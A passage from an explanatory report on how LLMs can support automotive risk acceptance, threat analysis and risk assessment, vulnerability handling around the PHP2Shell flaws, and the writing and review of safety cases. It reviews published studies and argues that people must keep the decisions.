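HSE says these figures came from deliberation and negotiation, not accident data alone, and reflect what the people affected value. It warns against applying them rigidly. The limit for accidents that could kill 50 people or more comes from the case of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE has been revising its guidance for inspectors but said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles.

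### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when it is already within a limit. Engineers usually call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the 2025 guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, the company must ask what more it could do and why it should not do it. It may reject a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant.

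The two tests are separate. A company may have done everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk. A company with a very small risk has still not met its duty if it could easily reduce that risk further.

In this invented example, a carmaker could add a second torque sensor to the motor controller for £4 per car, or £2 million for 500,000 cars. Engineers expect the sensors to prevent 0.4 deaths over the life of the cars. The company values preventing one death at £2 million, so the benefit is £0.8 million and the cost is 2.5 times the benefit. Deciding whether that cost is grossly disproportionate requires judgement.

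The law does not define a ratio. ONR cites suggestions that John Locke, a former head of HSE, made at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: a factor of up to three for workers, about two for low risks to the public and around ten for higher ones. The carmaker could leave the sensor out if the factor were two, but would have to fit it if the factor were three.

A better model could change the answer by improving the estimate. If the sensors would prevent 0.6 deaths, the cost would be only 1.7 times the benefit, and the carmaker would have to fit them under either factor. But if 0.4 is correct, a more accurate estimate won't help the company choose between a factor of two and a factor of three. It has to decide how much extra it owes to people its product might kill. ONR adds that a calculation like this can support an argument but can never be the whole argument, and that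 a court may make the final decision in a dispute.

### Who bears the risk

The expected number of deaths also doesn't show who would die. In the motor controller, engineers can make the inverter cut the torque as soon as two signals disagree slightly. This protects a pedestrian in front of the car from a sudden surge, but it will cut the power more often when nothing serious is wrong, perhaps in the fast lane of a motorway with a lorry close behind. Becker and colleagues rated both hazards, uncontrolled propulsion and loss of power, ASIL D. When engineers set the threshold, they shift risk between the people inside the car and the people around it.

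The people inside the car benefit from the journey, and a driver who knows about the danger can choose another car. A pedestrian gets nothing from that journey and has no say in it. HSE allows for such differences by making its limit for the public ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

Averages can mislead here as well. In the 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, which was below HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. HSE took enforcement action anyway. Some of those killed were tenants, often young people, whose landlords had saved money by skipping a cheap safety check.

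A human manager at the carmaker doesn't have the pedestrian's consent either, and signing the decision doesn't replace it. Nobody can ask every pedestrian, so society relies on indirect forms of consent. People can influence the limits on risk and challenge decisions afterwards through laws, regulators, public inquiries and courts. The manager acts within those limits, under rules about who may accept which risk, and may have to defend the decision to the people it harmed.

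An AI system might one day predict very accurately which risks the public would tolerate. Regulators could use its predictions as evidence, much as they use surveys. But even if the system correctly predicts that people would agree to a risk, they have not yet agreed to it. The public also could not hold the system to account if its prediction were wrong.

### Dividing the work

An LLM can help by proposing ratings, looking up crash data and arguing for a stricter grade than the team chose. Engineers should rate controllability themselves before they see the LLM's proposal. They should also examine every QM rating, because later steps in the lifecycle are unlikely to reconsider a discarded hazard. The record should give the evidence for each rating and describe the driver the analysts assumed.

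The person who accepts the remaining risk needs a different record, which lists who is exposed, which further measures the company rejected, and why. An LLM can assemble most of this. For the motor controller, the record must also include the limits on unwanted acceleration, which Becker and colleagues left open.

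## Threat analysis and vulnerability handling

In the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), engineers estimate how much effort an attack would take, because they cannot rate its risk from failure statistics. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out the steps but lets companies choose a method for finding and rating attacks, as Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*.

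### A forged torque command

Engineers start by listing assets. In the motor controller, one asset is the torque command that the powertrain module sends to the inverter controller. Its integrity needs protection, which means the inverter controller should act only on commands the powertrain module really sent.

A damage scenario describes the harm to road users, in this case a car accelerating into a pedestrian. Engineers rate its impact on safety, finances, the car's operation and privacy, from negligible to severe. They rate a collision that could kill somebody as severe.

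The threat scenario describes what could cause this damage. ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example in which somebody forges the signal that controls the headlamps, so that they go out at night and the car hits a tree. Engineers can adapt this example to the motor controller by describing a forged torque command that the inverter controller accepts as genuine.

An attack path is the series of steps an attacker would have to complete. It might start at a wireless interface, pass through the gateway that guards the car's internal network and end at the inverter controller. Engineers rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. If several paths lead to the same threat, engineers can use the highest rating, so missing one easy path can do more harm than missing many difficult ones.

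Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The company then avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk, and only an authorised official should decide to retain it.

| Step | Entry for the torque command | What an LLM can draft | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Torque command, integrity | Asset list from the system description | Whether the description matches the car |
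| Damage | Car hits a pedestrian, severe | Scenarios and impact ratings | Whether the ratings agree with the HARA |
| Threat | Forged command accepted as genuine | Threats in each category | Which attackers to consider |
| Attack path | Outside interface, gateway, inverter controller | Diagrams of possible paths | Whether each step would work on this car |
| Feasibility | Low | Points for each factor | How much time and skill to assume |
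| Risk | 3 out of 5 | Nothing, since a program can look it up | Which risk table the company uses |
| Treatment | Reduce: require proof of the sender | Security goals, requirements, firewall rules | Whether the remaining risk may be run |

Companies have a practical reason to want AI's help with TARA. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) cites interviews in which 15 practitioners found TARA labour-intensive because they lacked automated tools. The paper also cites an LLM-assisted method that turns TARA results into firewall rules for a car's internal network, so AI can already help draft the last step as well as the early ones.

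### How well LLMs model threats

The strongest practical results come from DefenseWeaver, a tool that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*. An engineer gives it a model of the system and a threat scenario with a start and an end point. A program divides the routes between those points into small pieces. One LLM agent proposes attack methods for each piece, another joins them into a tree of possible paths, and a third rates their feasibility.

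In four vehicle projects, testers confirmed 11 attack paths the tool had suggested, and the manufacturers fixed them. The carmaker Xiaomi and the supplier UAES have adopted the tool, which has generated over 8,200 attack trees. Seven security professionals drew their own trees for the four vehicle projects, as well as for a drone and a ship's navigation system, then scored the tool's trees and one another's. The tool's trees scored 105% higher than the experts' for novelty, 44% higher for matching the actual system and 6% higher for logic. Some experts had included components the system did not have, or overlooked differences between two similar cars.

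This is impressive for a tool built on GPT-4. But the testers used a rating of medium or above to pick candidate paths for testing. That was a sensible use of their time, but the 11 successes are little evidence of whether the tool's low ratings were right. A path with a wrongly low rating could go untested and stay in the car. The engineers also supplied the threat scenarios, so the study does not show that the tool would have identified the forged torque command on its own.

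In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs could reconstruct four published attacks on cars. They removed each attack from the tool's database and left out the car's name. Eight models each tried every attack ten times, for 320 attempts in all. The score, out of 100, depended on an unbroken chain of valid steps, so a model that made an early mistake also lost the points for everything after it. The three proprietary models averaged 59 and the five open-weight models 39.

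The models got an attack's point of entry at least partly right in 95% of attempts and its effect on the vehicle in 99%. For the middle stage, where the attacker's code runs, the figure was 15%, because this stage depends on details of the particular car. The middle of an attack path largely determines how long the attack takes, so the models were weakest on the information that matters most for a feasibility rating. Pi and colleagues leave it to experts to validate feasibility.

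Even the score of 59 may be too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the attempts, including its own, and came first among the eight models tested. Removing the database changed the scores by less than 1.2 points. The four attacks are well documented, so the models may have memorized them in training.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight small open models on a narrower task, sorting six threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Across 52 configurations, neither a larger model nor extra training on security or telecoms text made the answers reliable. Frontier models may do much better, but a company that has to keep its designs on its own computers may be limited to models like these.

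*AegisShield* (Grofsky, 2025) compared over 8,000 AI-generated threats with 243 from 15 expert case studies. Its tool matched 85.4% of the threats it generated to techniques in a public catalogue of attacks. A match shows that a threat resembles a known attack, but not that it applies to the product being analysed. A threat with no match may be a new one that the team most needs to know about.

### A feasibility rating that expires

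Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for rating attack feasibility. In the attack-potential method, engineers score an attack on five kinds of difficulty and add up the points. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the point values.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
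| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose that forging the torque command would take an expert up to six months, and that the other three factors score 0. The total is 17 for time plus 6 for expertise, or 23, so feasibility is low. If AI help lets a merely proficient attacker succeed within a month, the total falls to 4 + 3 = 7 and feasibility is high. In the standard's example risk table, the risk value for a severe impact then rises from 3 to 5, even though neither the car nor the signed document has changed.

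This reduction in time and skill is an assumption, and its effect depends on the other factors:

| Other factors | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| All score 0 | 23, low | 7, high |
| Specialised equipment (4) | 27, very low | 11, high |
| Difficult window of opportunity (10) | 33, very low | 17, medium |
| Both (14) | 37, very low | 21, low |

Most of the change comes from the time. Reducing only the time would bring the total in the first row to 10 and the rating to high, while reducing only the required expertise would bring the total to 20 and leave the rating low. The time score also rises sharply at one month. An attack that takes five weeks scores 17, the same as one that takes six months, so AI help could remove most of the work without changing the rating. Saving one more week would cut the total by 13 points.

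Ratings could change this abruptly even before attackers had AI. Breier and Hou found that publishing a physical attack on car electronics can lower its points for time and expertise by up to 16, the same drop as in the example. The first attacker may need months of research, but others can follow the published procedure. The assumed attacker also matters, because an owner has unlimited access to the car while a stranger may have only minutes. Depending on these assumptions, one of the four attacks they rated could receive any of the four possible ratings.

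A company could avoid the problem by using another of the standard's example methods, which rates an attack only by how close the attacker has to get. An attack over a network is always rated high, and one that needs physical access is always rated very low. AI would not change these ratings, but neither would the quality of the protection inside the car, so the method would leave out most of what the company needs to know.

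It is better to treat the rating as a judgment that can go out of date. The record should give the time, skill and AI help that the team assumed for the attacker, and the events that would reopen the rating, such as a published attack on a similar component or a marked improvement in AI models. An ordinary program could recalculate every rating with the assumed attack time one level lower and list those that change. Engineers could review these first, starting with risks the company has retained.

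Breier and Hou propose assuming that a product has no resistance to a physical attack step until there is evidence that it does. A company could apply the same rule to the "six months" figure, accepting it only after capable testers have tried the attack with current AI tools.

DefenseWeaver stores the scores that engineers have corrected and retrieves them as examples for new analyses. If the engineers assumed an attacker without AI, the tool may carry that assumption into the TARA for a new car.

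### The PHP flaw from 2024

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that a core developer had noticed one of them in 2024. Somebody suggested at the time that it might be exploitable, but nobody found a way to exploit it, and the team gave priority to clearer problems.

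Researchers later found a working attack with help from OpenAI's models. In Tredger (2026), *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, the BBC's Joe Tidy says the developers were right to worry but lacked the skill to work out the attack without AI. Nobody had given the flaw a formal TARA rating, but the team had in effect judged an attack infeasible. That judgement was out of date within two years, and a car can stay on the road for much longer.

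The feasibility judgement caused only part of the delay. The security team also drew up several fixes and spent months unable to choose between them. One would have broken existing programs, another would have made it easier to knock servers offline, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation, which funds some of the developers, called the delay a "structural failure" of the team's decision process and resources.

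An LLM could probably have drafted all three repairs and estimated how many extensions each would affect. The team would still have had to decide which users should bear the burden, and that was the decision that delayed it.

### More findings than people can check

For more than a year, AI systems have been able to find and repair some software flaws on their own. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. According to DARPA, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

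*LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports largely negative results from using an LLM to confirm suspected weaknesses in automated-driving software by running the code. The main obstacle was building the software faithfully and verifying that the suspect code had run. An engineer who receives "not confirmed" from such a tool therefore has to check whether it tested the code at all.

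Anyone can use an LLM to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist, and maintainers of open-source software have to deal with these reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of the year's security reports looked like worthless AI output and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

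daily.dev's *The PHP Foundation launches an ecosystem security team* describes similar pressure on volunteers who maintain small PHP projects. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a paid post for someone to mediate between researchers and maintainers in urgent cases.

Someone using an LLM can write a vulnerability report in minutes, but a specialist may need hours to check it. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the team gives no verdict until one of its members has read the report and tried to reproduce the flaw. An LLM can help with triage by merging duplicate reports, checking whether the named function exists and preparing a test.

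AI should not reject vulnerability reports on its own. In 2024, a filter that required a working attack would have rejected the PHP flaw, which was then only theoretical. If a report fails for lack of proof, someone should record that reason so the team can reassess it when better tools are available.

Companies that use other people's software also have to match newly published vulnerabilities to their own products. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) covers part of this work, linking published vulnerabilities to a catalogue of attacks on cars. It cites earlier benchmarks in which LLMs were too unreliable to work alone.

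### Severity in a particular product

Published flaws usually come with a severity score from 0 to 10. A rumour gave the PHP flaws a 10.0, but the actual score was 9.2. This difference mattered less to most administrators than whether their own server was vulnerable. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the researchers had demonstrated an attack on one common server set-up. They judged from the source code that several others were also exposed, but had no complete attack for those. The rumours also recommended the wrong temporary protection, so an administrator who followed them might have believed their server was protected when it was not.

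A carmaker also has to work out what a general score means for its own product. A flaw scored 9.2 may be a minor problem in an entertainment unit with no route to the torque command, while a flaw scored 6 in the gateway could be urgent if it completes an attack path in the TARA. An LLM can list every car model that contains the affected software and point out the relevant paths. A security engineer who knows the car has to confirm that the units really are separated, because if they aren't, the more dangerous flaw would be left at the bottom of the list.

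### When to tell the world

Developers normally keep a flaw secret until users can install a fix. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that publishing the fixed code, or even a revealing title for the change, discloses the flaw. Developers therefore have to prepare the fix in private and release it everywhere at about the same time.

The PHP team had planned its release for 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, identifiers for the two flaws began to circulate online. The team brought the release forward by a day but did not publish the fix immediately, because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to install it. That evening Calif, one of the firms that had reported the flaws, accidentally published a video of a working attack. In a notice quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*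 (Redmond, 2026), the PHP team reserved the right to release even earlier if details became public or attacks began.

The software supplier Chainguard shipped the fixes before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified doing so. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up and that the decision was wrong. However, Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first exploitation attempts took place on 17 October, four days before the official release.

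If attackers already knew about the flaws, withholding the fixes left Chainguard's customers exposed for little benefit. If attackers did not know, releasing the fixes early could have helped them attack everyone else. An AI tool can watch for signs of attack and estimate which situation is more likely. But whoever decides when to release the fixes is also choosing how much danger to impose on other companies' users to protect their own, and should be someone those users can identify and hold to account.

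### How fast to patch

A published fix protects users only after administrators install it, and installing it in a hurry carries its own risks. On 19 November, PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete repair in October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another serious flaw had become public two days after the October release, and PHP was still preparing a fix almost four weeks later (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Users faced some danger both when the team rushed a repair and when it took weeks to prepare one.

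The US National Security Agency suffered an outage in the same month. The Associated Press reported that the director of national intelligence blamed the outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Whether the agency should have waited depends on how soon someone would have attacked the unpatched systems, and patching them removed the chance to find out.

The argument over PHP has the same difficulty, because a small number of successful attacks could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that administrators patched in time. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but that there were no reports of mass exploitation. By December, Irei (2026) had asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

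A carmaker that discovers a way to forge torque commands faces a harder version of this choice. Suppose its engineers, with AI help, write a patch overnight that makes the inverter controller check the sender of every command. If the check is too slow or rejects genuine commands, cars may lose power on the motorway, a hazard that Becker and colleagues rated as strictly as uncontrolled propulsion. Testing the patch for another two weeks would reduce that risk but leave every car open to the attack in the meantime.

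The company could disable the outside connection the attack needs while it tests the patch, or update a few hundred cars first. An LLM can draft the patch, the tests and the case for each option. The people responsible for safety and security have to choose together, because considering only the attack favors patching tonight, while considering only the loss of power favors waiting.

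## Writing and challenging the safety case

The patch will change how the inverter controller behaves, whichever date the carmaker chooses for it, so somebody has to explain in the safety case why the car is still acceptably safe. A hazard analysis lists dangers and a test report lists results, while a safety case is the argument that those results are good enough. Security engineers write similar documents about attacks, and researchers call both kinds assurance cases.

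### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, a statement that is either true or false. The argument explains why several smaller claims together support the main one. Evidence, such as a test report, supports the smallest claims. The context states what the claims apply to, such as which car and which roads. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without supporting it.

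Engineers often draw these parts as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for steps of argument and circles for evidence. A small, invented argument for the motor controller might contain these entries:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The risk from torque that nobody requested is acceptably low. |
| Context | One car model on public roads, with stated limits on unwanted acceleration |
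| Argument | Unrequested torque comes from hardware faults or forged commands, and the design protects against both. |
| Claim 1 | The powertrain module detects any single hardware fault and reaches a safe state before the acceleration exceeds the limits. |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Report on tests in which engineers caused faults on purpose |
| Claim 2 | The inverter controller rejects forged torque commands. |
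| Evidence for claim 2 | Report on an attack by security testers |
| Assumption | Other vehicle systems send correct torque requests. |

The main claim could be false even if both smaller claims are true. A software error in the cruise control could produce a genuine but wrong torque request, which is neither a hardware fault nor a forgery. The assumption excludes this case from the argument. Claim 1 also has no definite meaning until somebody sets the limits, which Becker and colleagues left open.

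A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It can challenge a claim (a test driver felt the car surge), an inference (the argument leaves out a third cause) or the evidence (the security testers attacked an older version of the software).

Real safety cases can be very large. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Writing and revising one can take months, so researchers have tried using LLMs to write the argument, look for defeaters and score the finished case.

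### Filling in a pattern

Engineers often reuse the structure of an argument that worked before by keeping it as a pattern, a template with placeholders for details such as the system's name and hazards. In *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), Odu, Belle and colleagues rewrote published patterns as text rules and used GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to fill them in for four systems. They tried eight combinations of background information, with five runs of each per model and system, which produced 320 cases.

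They then measured how close each case was in meaning to one that people had written from the same pattern, on a scale where 1 meant identical text. The best median scores were 0.92 for both a drone's collision avoidance system and an underwater vehicle, 0.81 for an infusion pump and 0.71 for a messaging server. With no pattern or background information, no median score exceeded 0.23.

A generated safety case can score high and still differ greatly from the human-written one. The human-written case for the underwater vehicle has 24 elements. In one set-up, GPT-4o produced a case with 42 elements and GPT-4 Turbo one with 18, yet the two models' median scores in that set-up were 0.88 and 0.89. The pattern requires "one or more" branches at certain points. Where the human authors had three branches, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one, so if each branch covers a hazard, its argument leaves out two hazards.

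GPT-4o did the opposite and developed two branches that the human authors had left unfinished. Some of that text may be useful. But readers can see from an unfinished branch that work remains, and they lose that warning when an LLM fills the branch with plausible text.

Odu, Belle and Wang, in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, applied the method to self-driving software. They first wrote a safety case by hand for the component that predicts where other road users will move. This produced sixteen artefacts, including safety requirements and descriptions of the system, and a finished case with 38 elements. They then asked GPT-4o to recreate the case, five times with detailed background information and five times with only a short request.

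| Measure, averaged over five runs | With background information | Short request only |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the human text | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The background information included artefacts from the researchers' own work on the case, so people had done much of the analysis before GPT-4o started. The result is good evidence that the model could arrange a finished analysis as an argument, but weak evidence that it could do the analysis itself.

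The human version is also a doubtful standard. It requires the software to predict an obstacle's future position with an average error of 0.001 metres, but nobody can predict a pedestrian's next steps to the millimetre. Two of the paper's co-authors reviewed the first draft and gave it an average of 1.28 on a scale where 1 is best. Baidu's engineers had not reviewed it. A model would gain similarity points for copying the 0.001-metre requirement and lose them for questioning it.

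*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to ordinary industrial work. A small company must show that its wildfire monitor complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. An LLM agent searched the company's design documents, test reports and records, refining its queries as it went, and wrote 70 assurance cases covering seven of the Act's requirements. The model ran locally, so the documents never left the company's control.

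Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 referred to a source. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 as a useful sign of gaps in the company's documentation. That may be right, but the search could also have missed a document, or the model could have invented evidence. Somebody has to check which it was. The 307 references need checking too, because the measure covers traceability, not correctness.

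The team also trained a second model to judge whether each statement supports the one above it. In a test on at most 30 pairs of statements from an independent auditor's records, it was right 88% of the time. It compares wording and does not examine the evidence. For the motor controller, it might accept "security testers failed to forge a command" as support for claim 2 even if the testers had attacked last year's software.

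### Proposing defeaters

People who set out to prove a claim tend to overlook evidence against it. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) cite the crash of a Nimrod military aircraft as an example of this confirmation bias. They were among the first to test whether an LLM could raise doubts that people miss.

The researchers used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They gave it 61 claims from a safety case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and six claims about a drone's battery. They gave it the claims one at a time, with no description of either system. Human analysts had already recorded 123 defeaters for these claims. GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17.

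It also suggested five plausible defeaters for the drone that the analysts had not recorded. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging interference, such as attacks by birds, which do happen. Other suggestions were far-fetched or repetitive.

The 17 misses are the most useful part of the study. GPT-3.5 had trouble with defeaters that challenged an assumption hidden in the claim. One claim was that the collider's protection system would respond to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might produce a false all-clear. GPT-3.5 raised other problems but did not question the choice of signal.

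*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a tool that asks an LLM for defeaters, which engineers then review. Three reviewers assessed 171 of its suggestions. About 52% of the suggestions gave concrete details of what the problem was, where it lay in the argument and why it mattered, and about 5% were beyond repair.

Eight practitioners then used the tool while working on safety cases and adopted about 32% of its suggestions. About 30% of the defeaters in this trial came only from the LLM and about 23% only from the practitioners. A team that replaced its own search with the tool's would have missed that 23%. Viger recommends the tool as a supplement, and the practitioners found it especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

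Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality because experts disagree about what makes a defeater good. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts who reviewed defeaters in an earlier study agreed little. The paper proposes using a trained classifier to rate defeaters instead. A classifier can apply one standard consistently, but its ratings can't show which expert's standard was better.

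### Scoring a finished case

Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review four published assurance cases. Each model judged whether a reader could follow the argument, whether its structure was correct, whether it was complete and unambiguous, and whether it was convincing. Three prompt styles, each run five times, produced 960 reviews. Each review included a score from 1 (flawless) to 5 (totally flawed).

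The models' average scores were similar, mostly close to 3, but their scores for individual cases differed. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the criteria and prompts, it ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A company free to choose the reviewing model could also improve its score without changing the safety case. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4.1 gave the four cases an average of 2.5 for how well a reader could follow the argument, while DeepSeek-R1 gave them 3.5.

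The written comments were more useful than the scores. One case claimed that an infusion pump was protected against overdosing a patient, but offered no argument or evidence. DeepSeek-R1 found this gap and suggested what evidence to add. However, all four models sometimes missed claims with nothing beneath them in the tree, which an ordinary program can find. Gemini 2.0 Flash also reported that a supported claim had no evidence, apparently because two claims had the same label.

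The models' suggestions were generally most useful on structure. They were less useful on completeness and ambiguity, partly because the models had no access to the documents that the cases cited and so reported problems that those documents would have resolved. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. The exact figures deserve less weight than the kinds of error, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and one researcher rated all 960 reviews.

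Yu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that human reviewers of very long cases may end up judging the presentation because the argument is so hard to extract. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) adds that it may be difficult to tell whether a person or an LLM wrote a case, especially a very large one. Because an LLM can make a weak argument look tidy, neat formatting is poor evidence that somebody thought carefully about the content.

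### NASA's critique

NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed the evidence for such tools in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and found 14 works. Seven proposed using LLMs to write arguments, six to suggest defeaters and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic, with some overlap. Only eight described a study of whether the method worked.

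Four studies tested the model's knowledge of notation, with questions such as whether an element can have more than one child. The answers are in online manuals, and someone can know every GSN symbol without knowing whether a torque sensor is reliable.

Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples appeared in papers published before the models' training cut-off, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. They also question whether the examples were worth reproducing, since most were small illustrations from academic papers and left out much of what aviation standards require. Some researchers faulted a model for producing the wrong number of defeaters, although nobody knows the right number.

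Other studies compared models or prompts with one another, but they usually relied on the same kind of human-written example and so have the same weaknesses. Graydon and Lehman conclude there was no evidence of an ability that extends to a full safety argument in any field.

Their objection about cost would remain even if the tests were better. Six of the 14 works hoped to save money, but the expensive part of a safety case is gathering data and thinking about it, and an LLM mainly saves typing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety case takes 1,000 hours, of which 100 are typing. A tool that does all the typing saves at most 10%, and that saving disappears if engineers need 100 extra hours to check its text. If engineers skip 200 hours of thinking as well as the typing because the draft looks finished, the budget will show a 30% saving, three times the saving from typing alone, even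 though skipping that thinking is dangerous.

Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a machine is a different task from writing, and that nobody knew how well people supervise one in this setting. They also want a fairer comparison, because if an LLM has learned common types of defeater, a company could instead give its engineers a checklist of those types. Some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are failures that the hazard analysis should already have covered, so it is unclear how much the extra search adds.

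The critique is less convincing where it argues from the nature of LLMs. Graydon and Lehman describe them as producing text without regard for the truth. One of their examples is a Google AI overview that answered a search about safety cases for PES, probably meaning programmable electronic systems, with advice on masks and gloves. This is weak evidence about a current model working from a project's own documents. Even GPT-3.5 brought up the birds, and a current model with those documents can do some of the thinking, such as identifying a test that does not cover the condition in a claim.

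Guerra and Khlaaf's objection to AI-written licensing documents still applies even if the model is more capable. The engineers may end up with a good safety case but lack the understanding they need to change the design or investigate an accident.

### How much later work has answered

Ikhwantri and colleagues best answer the complaint about small published examples, because their agent worked from a real company's documents. But each of their cases covers a single legal requirement, and they did not measure whether the evidence was correct. In the Baidu Apollo study, the researchers wrote the reference case themselves, which reduces the risk that the model had memorised the answer, but their prompt included much of the human analysis.

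Yu and colleagues again used published cases, but included the recent Baidu Apollo case to reduce overlap with training data. Viger's trial is more relevant to how people work with such tools, because Viger observed practitioners using one. The trial did not compare the tool with a checklist.

None of these studies shows that a team with an LLM produces a sounder full safety case, or an equally good one more cheaply. To test this, researchers could give the same system to two teams, one with an LLM and one without, after planting several serious flaws in its design and evidence. They would then count how many flaws each team finds and measure how long it takes. They could answer Graydon and Lehman's other question by adding a third team that uses a checklist instead of an LLM.

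### Why a doubt is safer than a claim

Viger argues for using LLMs to propose defeaters because their inventions then create false doubt instead of false confidence, and so lead to too much caution. Suppose an LLM wrongly writes that the inverter controller checks a secret code on every torque command. Engineers who believe it may leave the car open to forged commands. If the LLM instead wrongly suggests that the code might fail in cold weather, an engineer spends a few minutes rejecting the idea.

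Engineers who have just rejected twenty false doubts may dismiss the next one too quickly, and at the adoption rate in Viger's trial, they would reject about two of every three suggestions. The advantage also disappears if the LLM answers its own doubts, because an answer such as "The code works at all temperatures, as the test report shows" is a claim that engineers have to check like any other.

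The same thing happens when a project treats the absence of doubts as evidence. "The tool found no defeaters" sounds like a test result, but its value depends on which flaws the tool can find. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim has a serious flaw, and the tool would detect such a flaw 85% of the time. If the tool never objects to a sound claim and finds nothing here, the chance of a flaw falls to:

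0.2 × 0.15 / (0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8) ≈ 4%

Now suppose the flaw would be in a hidden assumption, and the tool detects only 10% of those:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

The engineer sees the same message on the screen but has learned almost nothing from it. These detection rates are invented, but GPT-3.5 missed problems of this kind at the collider. Newer models may be better at detecting false assumptions, and a company could test this by planting some in an old safety case.

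An LLM asked for doubts will usually produce some, so a project is more likely to report that it has "resolved all defeaters". For the motor controller, the project could report this with twenty good answers about sensors and none about the cruise control, because the LLM was given the case's assumption that other systems send correct requests.

Updates carry a similar risk. Viger's group is also testing whether an LLM can list the parts of a safety case that a design change affects. Early results were good for narrow changes, such as replacing every copy of one argument pattern. After the patch to the inverter controller, such a list might correctly include claim 2 but omit claim 1, and then perhaps nobody would ask whether the new check delays the response to a hardware fault.

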